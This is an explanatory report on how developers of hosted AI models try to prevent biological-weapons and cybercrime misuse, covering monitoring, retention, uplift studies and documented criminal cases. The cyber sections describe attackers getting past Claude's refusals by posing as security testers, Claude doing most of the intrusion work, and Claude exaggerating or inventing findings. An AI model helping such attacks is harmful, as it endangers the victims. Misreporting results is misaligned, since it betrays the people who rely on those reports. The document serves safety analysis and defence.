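# Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI models sold as a service: biological weapons and large-scale cybercrime

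## What a developer selling access to powerful models has to prevent

Large AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series reach the public mostly as paid services. The developer, the company that trains a model and sells access to it, keeps the model on its servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Most customers want help with code, letters, homework or research. A few might attempt catastrophic misuse, which here means getting expert help towards a biological weapon or running cybercrime on a scale that human labour alone could not sustain. The developer has to stop those few without making the product useless to everyone else, and it often knows very little about who is sending a request. A safeguard is any measure the developer takes to make misuse harder, rarer or easier to detect.

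Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A home baker might make a decent sourdough loaf after one week with a model's advice, but need three weeks with cookbooks and videos. The uplift is then two weeks. If the videos were just as good, the uplift would be zero, however accurate the model's advice. Much of the worry about uplift concerns novices, meaning would-be attackers without specialist training in the field.

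A dual-use request is one that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. For example, an apprentice locksmith and a burglar might ask the same question about how a door lock works. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. If a quiz app instructs its model to keep the answers secret, a player who finds a wording that gets the answers out has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

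A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed, much as a spam filter sorts mail. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks, like a wedding invitation that lands in the spam folder. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A toy model that prices a flat at 3,000 euros per square metre plus 20,000 euros has two weights, and anyone who copies them can price flats without asking the model's maker. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone who holds them can likewise run the model without the developer's safeguards.

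### Who can see what

In a chat application, the developer runs everything from the login page to the model. It can see the account, the current conversation and any earlier conversations it has kept. It can block an answer, close the account, or have a less capable fallback model answer a request that a classifier has flagged. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps both users' prompts and Claude's answers, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

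A programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send the requests. A tutoring firm might pass on the questions of ten thousand pupils under one account. The developer still runs the model and receives every request, but the person making the request is its customer's customer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such firms attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This scrambled form of the username lets OpenAI trace abuse to one end user without having to cut off the whole firm. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

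Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer once it has processed the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the safety checks compatible with these agreements have looked at each interaction on its own. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic both hold that some dangerous misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic made retention for at least 30 days the default for its most capable models, which are listed in its *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can get temporary exceptions while Anthropic builds a version that lets customers store the records. OpenAI chose to keep zero retention and find another way to look for patterns across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires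 data logs* (2026) described a system, then being tested with early customers, that would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September 2026.

The developer sees even less when a cloud provider resells its model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do with Claude. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, AWS (Amazon's cloud division) copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. AWS monitors for abuse instead. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its own staff may review what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it stores only the flagged traffic. It can also suspend customers who break the terms.

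People disagreed from the start about who should hold these records. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that passing Bedrock customers' data to Anthropic would destroy the neutrality they were paying for (InfoQ, 2026). AWS now classes the setting that allowed this sharing as legacy and states in *Data retention* that it shares no customer content with model developers. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, so they should screen a single harmful request on any channel. But on Bedrock, Amazon is largely responsible for noticing a pattern over several weeks.

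### Greenblatt's question

The simplest safeguard to imagine is a model that refuses every dangerous request, but the models of 2023 did not do so reliably. In December of that year, Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* argued for more research on adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to keep behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. O'Gara cited an attack by Zou and colleagues that drew harmful behaviour from GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and from Claude 2 in 2.1%. He expected no quick fix because, after a decade of research and thousands of papers, the best systems still failed on three in ten inputs in a simple image-recognition test, even against a deliberately limited attack.

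Some methods had helped, though, and O'Gara thought even a partial defence was worthwhile, since most people do not know how to devise a new attack. He wanted robustness alongside other measures, such as removing hazardous knowledge from models and strengthening society's defences. He later said robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10% of the work of safety-minded researchers.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment that he agreed with almost all of this but thought O'Gara underrated the alternatives. In January 2024 he turned the comment into a post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He thought a developer could plausibly manage catastrophic misuse even if nobody can make any single model refuse reliably. A developer that serves its model over the internet can have other models and people read the requests, and it can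 ban users who send harmful ones. An attacker who needs many answers has to get past these defences many times.

Greenblatt's premise has held up so far. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, still described models as susceptible to jailbreaks even after safety training. In September 2026, OpenAI was still testing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks on it. Greenblatt had acknowledged, however, that the first really dangerous models might be much more robust than those of 2024.

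### Hundreds of requests, or a hundred thousand

The number of answers an attacker needs depends on the crime, and most of Greenblatt's proposal follows from that difference. For biology, he pictured a small team without top expertise that wants to build a weapon and gets stuck, perhaps as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. A model would help by giving them many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Greenblatt guessed that this would take at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands. He said that he was not a biosecurity expert and that his proposal might depend on this guess. If one to thirty very good answers were enough, the developer would have far fewer chances to notice the misuse.

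Cybercrime differs from biological weapons because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. Unless a model is far better than they are, it adds cheap labour, and the harm comes from volume. Greenblatt estimated that a developer that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might only need to keep cybercrime requests below about 100,000, which implies $1,000 of damage per request. A few hundred answers spread across ordinary cybercriminals would therefore add little to the total, whereas the same number given to one team working on a biological weapon could lead to a catastrophe. The estimate is a rough guess, not based on measurements, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to erase this difference.

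The cyber half of the contrast is less certain today. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' safety policies and found two common triggers for stronger safeguards: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack without human help. One request to the second kind of model could start a long operation against many targets, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of the damage.

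### The proposal and its cost

For biology, Greenblatt would first leave the relevant texts, especially those on virology and synthetic biology, out of the main model's training data, then check that the model is weak in the field. Researchers who need more would use a separate service with its own model. They would have to pass a know-your-customer check, in which the developer verifies their identity, for instance from a passport. They would also pay more, perhaps five times the normal price, partly to fund the monitoring. The service's model would have ordinary refusal training, but he attached little weight to it. The developer would rely mainly on a group of monitoring models, built differently from one another so that a single trick is unlikely to fool them all, and on human experts who read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 1% of the total. Anyone caught seeking a weapon would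 be permanently banned and referred to the FBI. Attempting a jailbreak would also bring a permanent ban, to keep attackers from practising until they succeed.

He added a test to the plan. Several red teams, groups the developer brings in to attack its safeguards so that it can fix the weaknesses they find, would try to get a moderate number of varied weapons-related requests, say fifty, past the safeguards. If they could do so without a very high chance of being detected, the plan would have failed.

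None of this applies neatly to cybercrime. A developer can hardly remove hacking ability from its main model, so Greenblatt saw no way to restrict the risky skill to a separate service. For the main service, he proposed running cheap monitors on every request and more expensive ones on a sample and on anything that looks odd, with people reading perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. Identity checks might be impractical there, and without them a banned user can come back. In that case, he would have the developer estimate the total damage and introduce the checks once it passed a set level. He also foresaw that privacy concerns might block the plan, and suggested that developers teach customers not to expect secrecy from powerful models. The dispute over 30-day records shows how strongly some customers object to that.

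O'Gara liked the plan but objected that automated monitors are AI systems too, which attackers can fool like any other. He roughly estimated the cost of having people read everything instead. If a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month and sends ten requests a day, reading them at fifteen seconds each would take an hour and a quarter a month. That comes to 6.25 dollars at a wage of 5 dollars an hour, and 18.75 dollars, nearly the whole subscription, at a wage of 15. The monitors therefore have to filter out most requests before a person sees any, and the less robust they are, the more the plan costs or the more attacks it misses. Greenblatt replied that the monitors can miss most of an attacker's requests and still catch the attacker, since one detection is enough for a ban. O'Gara accepted that the models of the day could probably manage this, but he was less sure about later ones, and he pointed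 out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

By the end, Greenblatt and O'Gara disagreed mainly about how much safety margin to want. Greenblatt did not deny that better robustness would help considerably, and O'Gara did not claim that a developer had to wait for it. Both assumed that the attacker has to use the developer's service. Greenblatt said that his measures would not prevent misuse of models whose weights are public, and he assumed that the developer had made its own weights hard to steal.

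### The layers a request meets

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five categories by function, and the Forum reused them for cyber the following year. In the order in which a request meets them they look like this, with detection appearing twice:

| Where | Category | Example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | Access control | Identity check; extra abilities for verified users only (trusted access) | Stolen identities; honest users without the right papers |
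| On arrival | Detection and intervention | Classifier reads the request | False positives on legitimate science |
| Inside the model | Capability limitation | Developer filters dangerous texts out of the training data | Useful knowledge goes too |
| Inside the model | Behavioural alignment | Training to refuse | Jailbreaks |
| On the way out, and for weeks after | Detection and intervention | Classifier reads the answer; staff and software watch the account | Privacy; hard to tell abuse from research |
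| Outside the service | Ecosystem measures | DNA suppliers screen their orders | Not every supplier screens |

Firms generally share refusal training and automated monitoring, but their other safeguards vary. The two threats differ most in capability limitation. The Forum describes it as common for language models in biology, mainly through data filtering, but calls the methods for cyber largely experimental. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that a developer could not remove hacking ability from its main model.

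The Forum's case for stacking imperfect layers depends on the layers failing independently. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, about one in a hundred will get past both. If the same jailbreak gets past both filters, the figure stays at one in ten and the second filter adds no protection.

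## How AI help could lower the barrier to biological weapons

Greenblatt pictured a small team that gets stuck trying to make a biological weapon, but a developer has to consider more kinds of people. They range from novices to state programmes, which need a commercial chatbot least because they have their own experts and facilities. In between are trained individuals, such as a disgruntled researcher who knows one area of biology well but little outside it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that novices might manage work that used to take years of training, and that experts might make something worse than they could have before.

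In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, observed that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. The article added that those who do rarely also have the biological expertise and resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will provide the missing skill to anyone with a motive.

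In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with science degrees, and it tried several times to make and release biological weapons. None of those attempts is known to have killed anyone. The cult also made nerve gas, which killed people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Broadly, an attacker has to find reliable information, obtain materials and equipment, make the laboratory work succeed, and turn the product into something that causes harm, all without getting caught. A chatbot can help most directly with information, and it might also help someone work out why an experiment failed. It cannot supply a laboratory, and some DNA suppliers check what their customers order. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that cheaper DNA and standard kits have already made materials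 less of an obstacle, so protection now depends more on attackers lacking know-how. Anthropic singles out biology for this reason and because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, though it still considers the danger a low-probability, high-impact risk.

### How much one kind of help is worth

Laboratory work takes a lot of knowledge that can be written down and a lot of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. For example, anyone can read how to reverse a car with a trailer attached, but few people manage it on their first try. A model can clearly pass on the written knowledge, and people mostly disagree about how much that helps a novice.

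Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes the sceptical case in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. Olvera points out that if a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is below 1%. Help with a few steps changes little. If a model raises the chance of success on two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of finishing roughly triples but is still small, rising from 0.8% to about 2.5%.

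If a model instead raises the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the chance of finishing goes up tenfold, to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that a group gets one attempt at each step and that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a patient group can try again, and a skilled one will tend to do well at every step. Olvera's numbers show why help with planning alone might not matter much, but experiments are needed to find out how many steps a model helps with.

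### What a test score measures

The cheapest experiment is to give the model an exam. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the widely used Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on problems that come up in laboratory work. Three dozen leading experts took portions of it in 2025 and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%.

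The experts' score sounds worse than it is. Questions of this type list between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A random guesser gets a four-statement question right one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the models' lead is large, and it holds in the experts' own fields. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

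Models have improved so much that some of these exams no longer distinguish between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many test tasks had stopped being informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks the researchers thought relevant to real-world risk. In an August 2026 statement quoted by the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that its own product, Fable 5, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others.

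None of this measures uplift, because the exam tests the model without a human user. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who use the model with similar people who have only the internet.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relayed a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies described detailed and dangerous answers. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman can recognise a good answer, but a novice often can't. His account is therefore good evidence that the chatbot could provide dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show what a novice would have done with it.

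### Planning and problem-solving at a computer

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone.

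The change since 2023 suggests that better models give better help with planning. But Anthropic itself calls such trials imperfect proxies, because participants didn't have to find materials, do laboratory work or keep going after a setback. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies for being very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

In their own, broader study, they gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants using AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus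 4, and compare their answers.

Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without the models. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

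On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for the experts. With AI, they also beat the experts on two of the other three test sets that had an expert score. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had a time limit and no AI, while the novices had ample time. The novice scores also come from only ten people, the non-scientists who took the written tests.

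In one set, AI made no clear difference. The group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Participants in that set had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to find it, which is part of what a model would have done. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from faster and better searching, and would be smaller for an attacker who already had the right documents.

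The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This finding is weaker than it might seem, because the figure includes people who never mentioned safeguards and doesn't measure how often a safeguard should have been triggered.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the question in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

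The participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them safety training and told them what each task should produce, but not how to produce it. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

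The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show much about whether AI helped. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The statistical interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high.

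Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish, far more than did. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

The results for individual tasks are slightly more favourable to the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

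The team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that it chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and some harm, but the estimated probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%. If a gain of 1.4 multiplied across the three core tasks, as in the seven-step example, the chance of completing all three would be nearly three times as high. The model's estimate was only 1.32 times as high, again with a wide interval. The trial therefore offers little sign that small gains compound, though it can't rule that out.

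The number of prompts participants sent also bears on Greenblatt's guess that a team would need at least hundreds of requests. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and the average participant attended 37 sessions, which comes to about 850 prompts each. They had no reason to limit their prompts, and nearly all of them failed to finish. But if real novices behave even roughly like this, a developer will have many chances to notice them, although a large share of the prompts would probably look like a biology student's homework.

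### How both results can be true

The laboratory study and the study by Zhang and colleagues gave people different work to do, but used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Older models therefore cannot explain why the laboratory result was weaker.

The expert who writes an exam question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory may see a cloudy flask and not know whether the cloudiness matters. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that experts can ask precise questions and spot a wrong answer, while novices may not know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this even in work done at a computer, where models working alone often beat novices using the same kind of models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5%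 alone, and the novices with AI scored 42.2%.

The participants in the laboratory trial were not expert AI users either. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But inexperience with the models does not seem to fully explain the results, because people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

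Newer tests are meant to resemble this untidy kind of work more closely. In *LabBench* (a different test from LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory records and asked AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, to decide what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, each meeting about 40% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores may understate their ability because the company behind the test reworked tasks that proved too easy and graded answers against what the laboratory had decided, even though a different choice might sometimes have been just as sensible.

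OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) starts from a related problem with existing tests, which often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model that does well on published figures may do much worse on everyday lab results.

A novice whose accuracy rises from 5% to 17% has more than tripled their score but still gets about five in six questions wrong. Someone who needs several right answers in a row might gain almost nothing from this, particularly if wrong answers look as convincing as right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

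### Were the mistakes in the plan or in the hands?

A closer look at the trial suggests that bad advice caused much of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one core task that began with a choice made entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had made that choice correctly, but only 12 went on to complete the task. The other 44 seemed to have failed because they lacked laboratory skill.

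But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan going into their final attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate from the earlier count. The rate for novices in general may be lower, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a planning error that a better model might have prevented.

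Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift. However, these findings are about the models' advice, and don't show that people who receive better advice will succeed in a laboratory.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI help would lower the barrier. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so a lack of information cannot be what has kept attacks rare. Biologists learn by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than fifty attempts. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that getting from genetic material to a working virus is not simple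 either.

SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this argument treats easy and hard skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Many people already have these skills, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

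Most of those graduates learned in a working laboratory with a teacher, which is Olvera's point. Outsiders can hardly check the claim that foundational skills are enough, because convincing evidence for it would be dangerous to publish.

Hong and colleagues' trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the people without AI or a teacher managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. In an earlier Anthropic pilot, all eight participants also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. But only about 6% of the trial's participants completed the core tasks, even though Active Site had provided a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials themselves. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

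Repeating the trial with 2026 models could largely settle this. Many more novices should finish if bad advice was the main obstacle, but if Olvera is right, most should start with a good plan and then fail at the lab work. The researchers would need more than 153 people, or easier tasks, to be sure of detecting the difference. Until then, the sceptics have the stronger case about what mid-2025 models did for novices. Their case is weaker for current models, which no longer make some of the planning errors that held novices back.

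### Trained scientists and specialised tools

The dispute about tacit skill matters less for users who already have that skill. A trained biologist can spot a model's wrong suggestions and carry out the right ones, so the same advice may help a biologist more than a novice. Neither of the 2026 trials measured how much AI helps trained biologists, who might gain the most from it. Hong and colleagues recruited only novices, and the experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison worked without AI.

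Some evidence suggests this concern is more than theoretical. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had repeatedly stopped attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported weapons work.

Experts can also use biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes and helps researchers look for new medicines. Many of these tools are awkward to use because a person has to know which one suits the problem, prepare the input correctly, write short programs and make sense of technical output. The Frontier Model Forum worries that AI agents will do more and more of this work for the user. It cites *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents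 can already choose and operate several tools in simple cases.

The evidence for uplift is strongest for computer work. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap on a biological coding task, where novices scored 78% with AI and 17% without it. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models match or beat human experts on well-documented technical procedures. The models' results are more mixed on tasks that require biological creativity, and they can't yet automate the whole process.

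Design tools could also make the worst attacks more harmful by helping experts create biological agents that do not exist in nature. In peaceful research, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genetic models called Evo to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Finding out whether a design works takes a laboratory and people who know how to use it, so for now this danger applies mainly to states and well-equipped groups. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* similarly treats lower barriers as the more immediate risk and AI-assisted design as the more severe one in the long term.

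Agents might eventually reduce people's need for their own laboratory, since some facilities already let customers run experiments remotely. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate longer stretches of biological work in the near future. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a weapons project by itself. The more immediate problem is a person giving an agent a series of technical tasks. The warning signs may then be scattered across programs, data files and calls to other software, and a safeguard that reads each chat message separately could miss them.

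## How AI help could enlarge cybercrime

Many people already hack for pay, as Greenblatt pointed out, and they are limited mostly by labour. Somebody has to look for weak targets, get in, find the valuable data, copy it and bargain with the victim, and few people can do all this well. A model adds harm mainly by reducing the labour needed for each victim and by letting less skilled people attempt crimes they previously lacked the ability to commit.

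### Attempts, success and loss

A simple formula separates these effects:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. Ten attacks succeed, and the damage is $1 million. If a model lets the same criminals attempt 10,000 attacks, the damage rises to $10 million. If it instead doubles the success rate, the damage is $2 million. If it instead helps them find more valuable data, so that each victim loses $150,000, the damage is $1.5 million. All three changes together would bring the damage to $30 million, because the factors multiply.

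Newcomers can add damage even if most of their attacks fail. Suppose experts make 1,000 attempts and 1% succeed, giving ten successes. If 10,000 beginners then make one attempt each and 0.2% succeed, they add 20 more. The damage triples, even though the average success rate falls below 0.3%. A model can therefore make a large difference even if the attacks it enables are clumsy.

Labour costs also determine which targets are worth attacking. An attack that takes $1,000 of skilled work and has a 1% chance of bringing in $50,000 loses $500 on average. If a model cuts the cost of the work to $100, the same attack makes an average profit of $400. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that in the cases the company's investigators found, AI lowered the cost of attacks but left the possible takings about the same, so targets that had barely been worth the effort became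 attractive.

Greenblatt guessed that causing $100 million of damage would take 100,000 requests, but automation has since made the number of requests a less useful measure of the labour involved. In a 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' software sent Claude several requests a second at its busiest. At two a second, 100,000 requests take about 14 hours. However, that campaign used thousands of requests and failed against most of its targets, so a single request may also do much less damage than Greenblatt's guess implies.

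### What the model did and what people still did

Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude, labels the groups it finds with numbers such as GTG-2002. The first two cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the third from its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and the other two from the September 2026 report.

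| Case | What Claude did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Looked for ways in, explored networks, sorted stolen data, worked out ransom sums and wrote the notes | Set the goal and preferred methods, ran the extortion |
| Ransomware kits (GTG-5004) | Wrote the difficult parts of the code | Directed the work, advertised and sold the kits |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations (GTG-1002) | Most of the hands-on intrusion work | Built the control software, chose targets, approved the main steps |
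| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Made sense of victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts, extracted data | Set general goals, turned the data into money |
| Espionage centred on Ukraine (GTG-20006) | Ran much of the phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had caught | Chose targets, refined the instructions |

The extortion case is the clearest example of AI saving a criminal labour. One criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files, whereas most ransomware locks them, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more. Anthropic doesn't say how much the victims paid, so the demands shouldn't be counted as losses.

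AI can supply technical skills that a criminal lacks. GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain, offered ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write the encryption, or fix it when it broke, without Claude. This help also reaches the kits' buyers, who need even less skill than the seller. But criminals could buy ransomware before chatbots existed, so how much one more supplier adds depends on whether the new kits are cheaper or better than those already for sale.

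Anthropic saw a similar dependence among North Korean operatives who take remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place. Some of those using Claude seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email unaided, yet they kept their jobs. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like ordinary work for an employer. Their fraud relies on work that looks competent, and it shows more directly than any of the intrusions how a model can replace training.

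### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers broke into a handful of them. They got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

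Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator's part took five to twenty minutes. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to gain further access, and what data to take.

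Jacob Klein, who leads the threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. He said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had to do this themselves. An attacker can build that software once and reuse it against every target, so the saving in labor was small for the first victim and would have grown with each additional one.

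The attackers had to use some of the effort they saved to check Claude's work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that this may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

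Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, also complained that the report left out indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to partners privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to shape regulation in their own interest.

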